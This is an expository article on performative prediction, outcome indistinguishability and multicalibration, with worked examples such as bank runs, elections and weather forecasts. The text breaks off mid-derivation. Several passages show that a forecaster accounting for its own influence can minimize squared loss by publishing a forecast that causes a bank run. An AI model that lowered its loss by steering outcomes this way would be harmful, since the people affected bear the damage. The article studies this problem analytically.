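# Outcome indistinguishability and performative omniprediction as alternatives to loss minimization

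## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Engineers usually train a forecasting system to minimize its loss, a score that is lower when forecasts better match what happened. Theoretical computer scientists have developed two other aims. A predictor achieves outcome indistinguishability when no test in a chosen collection can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predictor's own probabilities. Performative omniprediction means learning how outcomes respond to decisions, well enough that a single model yields near-best decisions for many different objectives. Minimizing loss is justified for events that a forecast can't influence, such as rain tomorrow, because with a suitable loss, a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probability. This justification fails when people's responses to the forecast affect the outcome, because the true probability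 then depends on what the forecaster reports.

Researchers call such forecasts performative, a term from the philosophy of language. A performative utterance, such as "I apologize", carries out an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The best-known example is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described the fictional Last National Bank, which was sound and fairly liquid in 1932. A rumour of insolvency makes depositors queue for their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that provokes the behaviour that makes it true. The prophet can then cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. By contrast, predicting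 the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. In a footnote, Merton added the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen.

Ordinary software now makes both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video site whose model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video. The site displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A navigation service that forecasts light traffic on a road makes its own forecast less accurate, because drivers switch to that road and fill it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe how a bank may charge a higher interest rate to a customer it rates as likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

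Merton's parable is not evidence that this happens often. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) reviews the available evidence. In the cleanest school experiments, researchers persuaded teachers at the start of the year that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had unusual potential. Those pupils later scored about 0.32 standard deviations higher on IQ tests than the rest, a real but modest effect. Bank runs did drive some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but Biggs found little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. Large depositors knew more about their bank's finances, and a solvent bank could survive by keeping their confidence.

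Biggs also revised the definition to cover beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", because it is sometimes hard to say what the truth was before anyone formed a belief about it. A belief is arbitrary if a different belief could have replaced it and created a different reality. This version is the one that matters for forecasting, because a public forecast can be perfectly accurate and still be arbitrary if some other forecast would have been accurate too.

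### Morgenstern's doubt and the replies of 1954

Economists had met the problem before Merton named it. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued in a thesis on economic forecasting that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that would make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe a reason to doubt that forecasters could correct for this reaction. Each time the forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for people's response, people respond to the adjusted forecast and make it wrong again. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train, where each man's choice of station depends on what he thinks the other expects.

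A small calculation makes the regress concrete. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a formula for elections in which a very confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Suppose the favourite would otherwise win with probability q. Publishing the forecast p moves the probability to

0.5w + (1 − w)q, where w = 4(p − 0.5)².

The weight w is 0 for a forecast of 0.5 and rises to 1 for a forecast of 0 or 1, so extreme forecasts pull the race towards a toss-up. Let q be 0.95. If the forecaster publishes 0.95, the favourite's chance drops to about 0.59. If the forecaster publishes 0.59 instead, the supporters turn out after all and the chance is about 0.94. Publishing 0.94 brings it back down to about 0.6. If the forecaster keeps correcting in this way, the forecasts end up alternating between roughly 0.64 and 0.91, and each is wrong once published.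 An accurate forecast does exist, because publishing 0.794 makes the favourite's chance 0.794.

In 1954, three scholars proved that, under fairly general conditions, some forecast will come true even after it is published. Herbert Simon wrote about bandwagon and underdog effects in elections. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about market prices, and distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else hears them. If forecasts and outcomes lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and R(p) is the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes p, then the forecast comes true when R(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of R. The gap R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because R(0) is at least 0, and cannot be positive at p = 1, because R(1) is at most 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the gap must therefore be zero for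 some p from 0 to 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side. If the pencil never lifts or leaves the square, the line must meet the diagonal, where outcome equals forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

To compute the fixed point, a forecaster has to know R, which includes how far people will believe the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani were therefore optimistic to infer that the serious difficulties of social forecasting were those of private forecasting. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, concludes that forecasters may never come to know the correct public forecast even where one exists. The theorem also doesn't show that trial and error will find it. When Roger Buck took the theorem to be about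 a sequence of corrected forecasts that gradually catches up with the public, Grunberg and Modigliani replied that he had misunderstood it. The election above supports their reply, because a fixed point exists even though the corrected forecasts don't converge. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, argues that the 1954 papers left open the algorithmic question of how to find an accurate forecast with a reasonable amount of data and computation when the response is unknown and one can only publish forecasts and watch.

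Some also doubted that a correct public forecast must exist. Barrow, in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices; Steven Durlauf, the reviewer he was answering, thought this missed the point. The objection has little force when the forecast is a probability, because the favourite's chance of winning can vary smoothly with the forecast even if each voter faces a yes-or-no choice. Continuity can still fail, however, when many people react to the same threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of market exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed only that in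 most cases of self-defeating prediction, at least one correct forecast exists conceptually.

### Loss, calibration and the distribution map

The modern debate needs more exact definitions of accuracy than "comes true", because most forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome cannot confirm or refute a forecast of 0.30.

A loss scores one forecast against one outcome. Let y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The squared loss of a forecast p is (p − y)², so a forecast of 0.30 costs 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Suppose for the moment that the event has probability q whatever the forecaster reports. Then the expected squared loss is

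q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report p appears only in the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability q. A loss is proper if this always holds. Squared loss is proper, and so is the logarithmic loss used to train large language models. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that all such results assume the forecast does not influence the event. If it does, q changes with p, and the algebra above does not settle which of two reports has the lower expected loss.

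A predictor is calibrated if, for every probability v that it uses, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases assigned v. Calibration rules out systematic exaggeration, but it is a weak requirement. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every day is calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Multicalibration is stronger because it requires calibration within each of many groups of cases. Both notions apply to performative forecasts if one compares the forecasts with the outcomes that occur after publication. The condition sought in 1954 is weaker than either, and Perdomo writes it as equality between the average forecast and the average outcome that results.

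In machine learning, forecasts also draw on information about individual cases. A predictor f takes the features x of a case, such as a patient's age and smoking history, and returns a forecast p. In ordinary supervised learning, the cases come from one fixed distribution, whichever predictor is in use. To describe feedback, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a distribution map, a function D that assigns to each predictor f the distribution of data D(f) that results from deploying f. In the basic version, this distribution depends only on f, not on which predictors were deployed earlier. A performatively stable predictor does at least as well as any rival on the data that its own deployment produces, while a performatively optimal predictor does at least as well as any rival when each is judged on the data that its own deployment produces.

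A distribution map can describe almost any reaction. The lending example contains two. The higher interest rate changes whether a customer defaults, while the customer's features stay as they were. But customers who learn how the model works may also alter their payment patterns to look safer, and that changes the features. Outcome performativity is the special case in which only the first sort of reaction occurs. In Perdomo's notation the data arise in three steps:

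1. The features x come from a fixed distribution, which the predictor does not affect.
2. The predictor issues a forecast p on the basis of x, possibly with some randomness.
3. The outcome y comes from a distribution that may depend on both x and p.

A response curve r(x, p) fully describes how a yes-or-no outcome depends on the forecast. It gives the probability that the event happens to a case with features x when the published forecast is p. A forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning accurate after its own effect is taken into account, exactly when r(x, p) = p.

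Medicine and education fit this description fairly well. A forecast of heart disease may change the patient's treatment and habits, and therefore the chance of disease, but it cannot change how much the patient smoked in the past. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend extra effort on them, which is meant to stop the prediction from coming true. The three steps assume that each outcome depends only on the forecast for that case, so they no longer describe the data if the failure of one bank frightens the depositors of another.

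### A bank with two accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues turn Merton's parable into a formula. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the three self-fulfilling forecasts. A forecast of 0.3 leads to a probability of about 0.25, and a forecast of 0.7 leads to about 0.72, so a forecaster who starts near 0.6 and keeps correcting the forecast will drift away from 0.6, towards 0.1 or 0.9.

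A cruder curve keeps what matters and makes the arithmetic trivial. Take one bank with weak loans on its books, hold its features fixed, and let p be the public forecast that it will fail. Depositors treat one half as the alarm level. Below it they leave their money where it is, and the bank fails only if its loans go bad. At or above it they run. The probability of failure is

r(p) = 0.30 if p is below 0.5, and r(p) = 0.98 if p is 0.5 or more.

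The only accurate forecasts are 0.30 and 0.98, because r takes no other values. A forecast of 0.30 is below the alarm level, so the bank fails with probability 0.30, and a forecast of 0.98 is above it, so the bank fails with probability 0.98. Publishing 0.10 understates the probability of failure, which is then 0.30. Publishing 0.60 understates it by more, because the announcement raises the probability to 0.98.

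The 1954 theorem does not apply to this curve because the curve jumps at 0.5, and the example was constructed to have its two fixed points. Reversing the curve removes them. Suppose the government rescues the bank when the forecast p is at least 0.5 and does nothing otherwise, so that the bank fails with probability 0.30 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. A forecast of 0.98 then leads to a failure probability of 0.30, a forecast of 0.30 leads to one of 0.98, and no single published number is accurate.

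The original version has the opposite problem, too many accurate forecasts, because depositors do what they expect other depositors to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers", in contrast to drivers choosing between two roads, who do better by avoiding the crowd. He finds that expectations determine the result in a population of trackers. A public forecast can then be correct if people fully believe it, even when no correct private forecast was available beforehand.

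If the forecaster publishes 0.30 for each of a thousand separate banks like this one, about 300 fail. If the forecaster publishes 0.98 for each, about 980 fail. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, and so is any mixture in which some banks get 0.30 and the others 0.98. An auditor who compares the published probabilities with the failures will find nothing wrong in either case, although the higher forecasts cause about 680 more banks to fail. The 0.98 is a stipulation, and real depositors probably react less strongly, given what Biggs reports about solvent banks. The example needs only that the response has more than one fixed point and that people care which one comes about.

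Oesterheld and colleagues mention two properties one might want in a highly capable forecaster. One is that it ignores its influence on the world. The other is that it chooses good fixed points over bad ones, which it can hardly do without considering that influence. They also suggest consulting such a system only where there is a single, desirable fixed point, but a depositor asking about this bank faces more than one. Forecasts of 0.30 and 0.98 are both accurate, and one of them ruins the bank, so somebody has to decide what to train the predictor to achieve.

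## The case for minimizing loss under feedback

The usual way to train the bank forecaster is to choose a loss and make it as small as possible. A developer can still do this under feedback by measuring the loss on the data that the predictor brings about. This loss is a single number, which the developer can estimate by deploying a predictor and waiting for outcomes. When feedback is weak, common methods such as periodic retraining and gradient descent already come close to minimizing it. The loss can also include goals other than accuracy, such as a penalty for each bank that fails.

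Perdomo (2023), in the thesis *Performative Prediction: Theory and Practice*, argues that the purpose of a forecast is often to influence outcomes. Doctors, for example, predict heart attacks in the hope of preventing them. On this view, a good predictor may both forecast outcomes accurately and steer them towards socially desirable ends.

### Stable and optimal models

The formal goal comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and write L(θ, φ) for the expected loss of model θ on data from D(φ), the distribution that a possibly different model φ brings about. In these terms:

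- The performative risk of θ is L(θ, θ).
- A model s is performatively stable if L(s, s) ≤ L(θ, s) for every rival θ.
- A model o is performatively optimal if L(o, o) ≤ L(θ, θ) for every rival θ.

Stability is easy to check. The developer deploys s, collects data and trains the best model for those data. If the new model does no better than s, s is stable. Optimality is harder to check because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the developer generally learns nothing from deploying one model about how another would perform once deployed.

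An example in the 2020 paper shows how the stable and optimal models can differ. Each case has a feature x, which is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts that an event has probability 0.5 + θx, and the event then happens with probability 0.5 + μx + εθx, where μ measures how informative the feature is and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

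Let μ and ε both be 0.2. For cases with x = +1, the stable model forecasts 0.75, which is the event's actual probability. The optimal model forecasts about 0.83, and the event then has probability about 0.77. The optimal model is less accurate, but its expected loss is slightly lower (0.183 rather than 0.188) because its more extreme forecasts move outcomes further from even odds, where events are hardest to predict.

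### Why retraining can settle down

When a deployed model starts to make larger errors, practitioners usually retrain it on newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied an idealized version:

1. Deploy the current model.
2. Collect data from the distribution that it brings about.
3. Find the model with the lowest expected loss on those data, and return to step 1 with that model.

A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold and the constants in them satisfy an inequality.

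- **Sensitivity** limits the feedback. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they bring about differ by at most εd. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness** limits how much the data affect training. Moving a data point by a distance d changes the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, by at most βd.
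- **Strong convexity** means that the loss curves upwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. It therefore has one lowest point, and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point.

Retraining converges if εβ/γ is less than 1. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

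The ratio comes from comparing two developers who deploy models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their expected losses differ by at most εβd at any point. The first developer's loss has zero slope at its minimum, so the second developer's loss has a slope of at most εβd there. That slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the second loss's minimum, so the two minima are at most εβd/γ apart. Retraining moves each model to the minimum of its developer's loss, and therefore brings the models closer together whenever εβ/γ is below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining then has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting model.

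For a single published probability under squared loss, β equals γ and the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that changing the forecast by one percentage point must change the true probability by less than one point. The corrected election forecasts never settled because this condition fails near the accurate forecast of 0.794. Raising the forecast by one point there lowers the favourite's chance by about 1.06 points, so each correction overshoots. The theorem also implies that only one stable model exists, so its conditions must fail wherever two different forecasts are self-fulfilling, as with Merton's bank.

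Dropping any one of the conditions can stop convergence. A loss that is linear in the parameters has no curvature, so the best parameters lie at one end of the allowed range. In a counterexample from the 2020 paper, retraining with such a loss alternates between the two ends forever, however weak the feedback. A sudden jump in people's response can also prevent convergence, as with the bank that the government rescues, where retraining alternates between 0.30 and 0.98.

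Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also used credit records of 18,357 people to simulate lending where applicants could adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, and diverged when they reacted strongly. Gradient descent, which takes one small step per round, also converged for weak reactions, although no simulated case met the theory's stricter condition for it. The inequality for full retraining cannot be relaxed in general, but particular problems may converge under weaker conditions than the worst case requires.

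The theorem fits large models poorly because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore studies retraining when the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

### When the stable model is the worst one

Retraining is meant to produce a stable model, but the developer's stated goal was low performative risk. The 2020 paper shows that if moving a data point by a distance d changes the loss by at most λd, then every stable model s and every optimal model o lie within 2λε/γ of each other.

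The proof bounds the distance d between s and o. On the data that s induces, s has the lowest loss, and strong convexity makes the loss of o higher by at least γd²/2. Evaluating o on the data it induces instead can lower its loss by at most λεd. Since o is optimal, its loss on the data it induces is no higher than the loss of s on the data s induces, so the reduction must be at least γd²/2. Hence γd²/2 ≤ λεd, and d ≤ 2λε/γ.

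A company whose forecasts only weakly affect the outcomes they predict can get close to the optimum by retraining regularly, without modelling those effects. This is a good argument for the ordinary practice of minimizing loss and retraining.

The bound is useful only if it is small compared with the range of possible models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows how badly retraining can do otherwise. In a one-dimensional version of its example, deploying θ always produces the data point z = εθ, and the loss is −βzθ + γθ²/2. The performative risk is therefore (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Let β and γ be 1, let ε be 0.75, and let θ range from −10 to 10. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to 0, as the theorem guarantees. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at the two ends of the range. Retraining from an optimal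 model, θ = 10, therefore converges to the worst one. The distance bound does not rule this out, because it allows a gap of 15 and the actual gap is 10.

On this problem, retraining leads to the worst model whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. The loss is artificial, but self-fulfilling forecasts can also make stability uninformative. In another example by Miller and colleagues, the model forecasts θx, and the outcome is then random with mean θx. Every θ is stable because the forecasts are always right on average. The optimal choice is θ = 0, because every outcome is then zero and the forecasts have no error.

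Their remedy is to estimate the response and minimize performative risk directly. The developer first deploys a series of randomly chosen models and fits a linear equation to how the data shift, then searches offline for the model with the lowest estimated performative risk. In the lending simulation, this method found more accurate models than two common forms of gradient-based retraining, even when feedback was weak. The search is dependable if the performative risk is convex. Miller and colleagues proved that it is convex when ε is at most γ/2β, half the limit for retraining, and the distributions for different models satisfy a technical condition on how they combine. For some simple kinds of response, the risk is convex however strong the feedback is.

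### The bank under squared error

For the bank with two accurate forecasts, the expected squared error of a forecast p is r(1 − r) + (r − p)², where r is the probability of failure that results from issuing p. The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from r.

| Forecast p | Resulting r | r(1 − r) | (r − p)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
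| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.1444 | 0.164 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.0196 |

Both accurate forecasts are stable, but only 0.98 is optimal. Its loss is less than a tenth of the loss at 0.30, because an almost certain failure is much easier to predict than a 30% risk. Although squared loss is proper, the forecast of 0.60, which is wrong by 38 percentage points, also has a lower loss than the accurate forecast of 0.30.

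The forecast that retraining settles on depends on the first one published. A developer who first publishes 0.4 sees 30% of such banks fail, changes the forecast to 0.30 and has no reason to change it again. A developer who first publishes 0.6 sees 98% of them fail and moves to 0.98. A learner that accounts for its own effect picks 0.98 from either starting point. The loss function is the same in all these cases, so predicting whether a system will cause a run requires knowing its training procedure and, for retraining, the first forecast, as well as its loss.

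Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the difference as one between learning and steering. If φ is the current model and θ a proposed replacement, the performative risk of θ is

L(θ, θ) = L(θ, φ) + [L(θ, θ) − L(θ, φ)].

The first term is the loss of θ on current data, which ordinary learning reduces. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from shifting the data. If the current forecast is 0.30 and the developer considers 0.98, the new forecast has an expected loss of about 0.67 on current data, more than three times the present 0.21. Its total loss is lower, at 0.0196, only because forecasting 0.98 causes a run, which makes the bracket about −0.65.

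### Putting the harm into the loss

A defender of loss minimization can reply that squared error was the wrong loss for this bank because it does not penalize the bank's ruin. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that depends on the outcomes themselves. A lender, for example, could penalize a high average default rate.

For the bank, let the loss be (p − y)² + cy, where y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of a failure. The performative risk is 0.21 + 0.30c at a forecast of 0.30, and 0.0196 + 0.98c at 0.98. The lower forecast is optimal once c exceeds 0.28. A learner that anticipates its effect would then publish 0.30, and the bank's probability of failure would be 0.30 instead of 0.98.

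The penalty does not affect retraining. When a developer fits a model to existing data, the banks in those data have already failed or survived, so the term cy adds the same amount to the loss of every candidate model. Retraining from 0.6 still ends at 0.98, however large c is. Miller and colleagues make the general point that a penalty of this kind leaves the set of stable models unchanged.

The reply therefore requires a learner that can predict the consequences of forecasts it has not yet made. It also depends on the choice of c. At c = 0.2, the optimal forecast still ruins the bank. A developer who later decides that failures matter more has to minimize a new loss.

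### Ordinary online learners

The convergence theorem for retraining does not cover strong reactions or sudden jumps. Without its conditions, a stable model may not exist or may be hard to compute. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids these problems by letting the developer choose at random among several models.

An online learner deploys a model, observes an outcome, updates the model and repeats. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same outcomes. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the outcomes are. For convex losses, gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps has this property.

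Farina and Perdomo consider a developer who runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then draws one of the T models at random for each new case. They prove that this mixture is stable up to an error of regret/T, on average over the outcomes observed during training. This means that no fixed model would outperform the mixture by more than that amount on the data the mixture brings about. The loss must be bounded, but the theorem makes no assumption about how people respond, so it covers threshold reactions and feedback that changes people's features as well as their outcomes.

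The proof is short. A no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the outcome, and a population that reacts to forecasts is one such opponent. The proof then only has to account for the differences between observed outcomes and their expected values, which average out to zero. For feedback that changes only outcomes, Perdomo had already derived stability from a form of calibration.

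Retraining becomes a no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses if the developer trains on all past data instead of only the latest batch. This would stop the alternating forecasts for the bank that the government rescues. Under squared loss, the best single forecast for past data is the fraction of banks that failed. When that fraction is below 0.5, no rescue comes and the next bank will probably fail, which raises the fraction. When it is at least 0.5, rescues bring it back down. The forecasts settle close to 0.5, and if about 29% of them are just below 0.5, half of the banks fail overall. Farina and Perdomo give a similar example in which the mixture is optimal as well as stable.

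For the bank with two accurate forecasts, the theorem holds whichever one the learner reaches, and which one it reaches may depend on chance. Suppose a developer starts with a forecast of 0.4 for a series of such banks and retrains on all past outcomes after each one. The first bank fails with probability 0.30. If it does, the failure rate is 100%, so the next forecast is 1 and depositors run. Later forecasts will almost certainly stay above the alarm level, because the runs keep causing failures.

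Farina and Perdomo extended the theorem to several companies whose forecasts affect the same people, and to populations that react to the whole history of deployed models. They say it explains why common training methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. That is true only in the sense that the developer ends up with no reason to switch to another fixed model. They leave open when stable models are also optimal.

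### Changes from outside

Some of the changes that a developer sees in the data have nothing to do with the predictor. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in each round as a mixture,

(1 − α)D(θ) + αP,

where P is a distribution that the model cannot influence and α is its share. Both P and α may vary from round to round.

Outside influences make retraining more stable, but they can also move the stable model that retraining approaches. Each round now multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ, so if α is always at least one half, retraining can tolerate twice as much sensitivity as before. But the stable model moves whenever P or α changes, and the bound on retraining's total excess loss grows with the distance it travels. Lee and Zrnic found both effects in a simulation based on a credit dataset of 30,000 people.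 A larger outside share reduced the excess loss when the outside component stayed fixed, but increased it when the component changed at random every round.

A fixed outside component can even remove the harmful stable forecast in the bank example. Suppose the forecaster publishes one number for many banks, and depositors at a share α of them never hear it, so those banks fail with probability 0.30 regardless. After a forecast of 0.5 or more, the overall failure rate is 0.98(1 − α) + 0.30α, which is below 0.5 when α exceeds about 0.71. High forecasts then no longer come true, and 0.30 is the only stable forecast.

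Lee and Zrnic also analyse a method that aims for optimal rather than stable models. The developer deploys two slightly different versions of the model, one to each half of the population, and shifts the model towards the version with the lower loss. Their guarantee requires the performative risk to be convex, which is easier when the outside share is large. The original bank's performative risk jumps at 0.5, so the guarantee does not cover it. If the developer used the method there anyway, with versions that forecast 0.45 and 0.55, the expected losses would be about 0.23 and 0.20, so the developer would raise the forecast and more depositors would run.

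## Passing tests instead of minimizing a loss

A bank forecaster that accounts for its own influence can lower its squared loss by causing a run. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed judging forecasts by tests instead of scores. They were answering an old question about what a probability means for a single person, and they developed the idea for outcomes that forecasts cannot affect, such as tomorrow's rain.

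### What a probability means for one person

Suppose a program predicts that a cancer patient has a 70% chance of surviving five years. The patient will either survive or not, and nobody can rerun the five years to count how often each happens.

One reading is that 70% of similar patients survive. This works if the program uses only a few facts, such as the patient's age and the shape of the tumour, because many patients then have the same data. But if the program uses the whole genome, almost every patient's data is unique. The group of patients with identical data then has one member, so its survival rate is either 0% or 100%.

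Another reading is that Nature assigns each case x a true probability q(x) and then draws the outcome. But outcomes don't reveal whether Nature uses probabilities like 0.7 or only 0 and 1. The statistician Philip Dawid concluded in *On Individual Risk* (2014) that there is no entirely satisfactory way to get from group frequencies to individual risks. He also tried taking individual risks as basic and asking what they imply about groups. That approach appears to give essentially unique values, but they are relative to a particular body of information and usually can't be computed.

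Measuring a predictor's loss does not help much in judging its accuracy, because expected squared loss combines the predictor's error with Nature's randomness and developers see only the total, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. For example, a forecaster who always announces 50% has a loss of 0.25 whether the outcomes are fair coin flips, which the forecast describes perfectly, or follow a deterministic pattern that the forecaster has missed.

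### Real outcomes and simulated ones

Dwork and colleagues ask instead for forecasts that nobody can refute by observation. For a predictor f, they compare two ways of producing data:

- **Real:** draw a case x and record its actual outcome y.
- **Simulated:** draw a case x in the same way, then draw an outcome ŷ that equals 1 with probability f(x).

A test, or distinguisher, is a function A that takes a case and an outcome and returns 0 or 1. The predictor f satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) with tolerance ε if every test A in the collection has

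|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ŷ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

A test might return 1 whenever the patient is over 70 and survives. A result of 1 is neither good nor bad. The predictor passes if the test returns 1 about as often with simulated outcomes as with real ones.

The true probabilities pass every test, because the two procedures are identical when f = q, but other predictors may pass too. Dwork and colleagues imagine that half of all people have a true probability of 1 and the other half 0, and that no efficient computation can tell which half a person belongs to. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone then passes every efficient test, although each forecast is wrong by 0.5. Dwork and colleagues take this to mean that a model that passes very demanding tests can be learned, but that it can still be wrong in a way no efficient test will detect.

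The idea comes from cryptography, where a simple deterministic procedure can produce strings that efficient observers cannot tell from random ones. OI does the reverse, using a simple random model to imitate a world that may be complicated and deterministic.

How strict OI is depends on the collection of tests. With a separate test for every possible set of people, only predictors close to q would pass, but many of those tests would be infeasible to run. Dwork and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, in which the tests compare the forecasts directly with Nature's probabilities, which nobody ever observes. Even very simple tests then force f to be almost equal to q.

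### What a medical board may see

Tests can also differ in how much they know about the predictor. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival under a certain treatment. The board receives patients' files, with outcomes that are either real or simulated, and it may have one of four levels of access:

1. **No access:** the board sees each patient's file and outcome, but not the forecast.
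2. **Sample access:** the board also sees the forecast for that patient.
3. **Oracle access:** the board can ask the program for forecasts about any other patient, for instance one who differs from the patient in the file only by age.
4. **Code access:** the board can read the program itself.

Seeing the forecast already makes a large difference to what a board can detect. Suppose every patient's true chance of survival is 0.5, and the program assigns each patient a forecast of 0 or 1 more or less at random. In any large, simply defined group, about half the patients survive and the average forecast is about 0.5, so a board without the forecasts finds nothing wrong. A board with sample access can check whether the outcome equals the forecast, which is always true of simulated outcomes but true of real ones only half the time.

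Oracle access is stronger than sample access only if the board can choose its questions after seeing the file. To prove this, Dwork and colleagues considered a board that must ask all its questions beforehand and keep only a short summary of the answers. One can build each possible summary into its own sample-access test, so a larger collection of such tests covers everything the early questions add.

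Dwork and colleagues conclude that where courts use risk predictions, auditors should at least be able to query the algorithm, not just inspect its past forecasts. But when tests can query the predictor (oracle access) or read its code (code access), a predictor that passes them may need far more computation than the tests do.

### Calibrated overall, wrong when the wind is in the east

Researchers on algorithmic fairness had already studied two related conditions, both defined for a collection of groups that may overlap. A predictor is multiaccurate if its average forecast in each group is close to the fraction of cases in that group where the event happens. It is multicalibrated if its forecasts are calibrated within each group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) presented multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. It showed that for any collection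 of large groups, however complicated the true probabilities are, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

A small example separates these conditions from ordinary calibration. A weather service issues forecasts for 1,000 days, 200 of which have an east wind.

| Wind | Forecast of rain | Days | Rainy days | Fraction rainy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
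| East | 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| East | 0.7 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Other | 0.3 | 400 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Other | 0.7 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |

It rains on 150 of the 500 days with a forecast of 0.3, and on 350 of the 500 days with a forecast of 0.7, so the forecasts are calibrated. They are also multiaccurate for the two kinds of day, because the average forecast is 0.5 for each kind and half the days of each kind are rainy. But the forecasts are useless when the wind is in the east, because it then rains half the time whether the service predicts 0.3 or 0.7. They are therefore not multicalibrated.

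One test returns 1 if the wind is in the east, the forecast is 0.3 and it rains. It returns 1 on 50 of the 1,000 days with real outcomes and on about 30 with simulated outcomes, a gap of about 0.02. If the test does not use the forecast and returns 1 whenever it rains with an east wind, there is no gap, since it returns 1 on 100 days with real outcomes and on about 30 + 70 = 100 with simulated outcomes.

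Gopalan and Hu describe a medical example in which a predictor of disease is calibrated for the population but not for patients with a certain medical history. If there are few such patients, the predictor's errors on them barely affect its overall calibration, but a doctor should not rely on it when treating them.

### From tests to groups and back

The match between tests and groups is exact when the outcome is 0 or 1. Write A(x, p, y) for a test that sees the case, the forecast p = f(x) and the outcome. Define

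c(x, p) = A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0),

which is the effect of the outcome on the result. Then A(x, p, y) = A(x, p, 0) + c(x, p)y for both values of y. The term A(x, p, 0) is the same for real and simulated outcomes, so it cancels when one subtracts. The simulated outcome has mean f(x), which leaves

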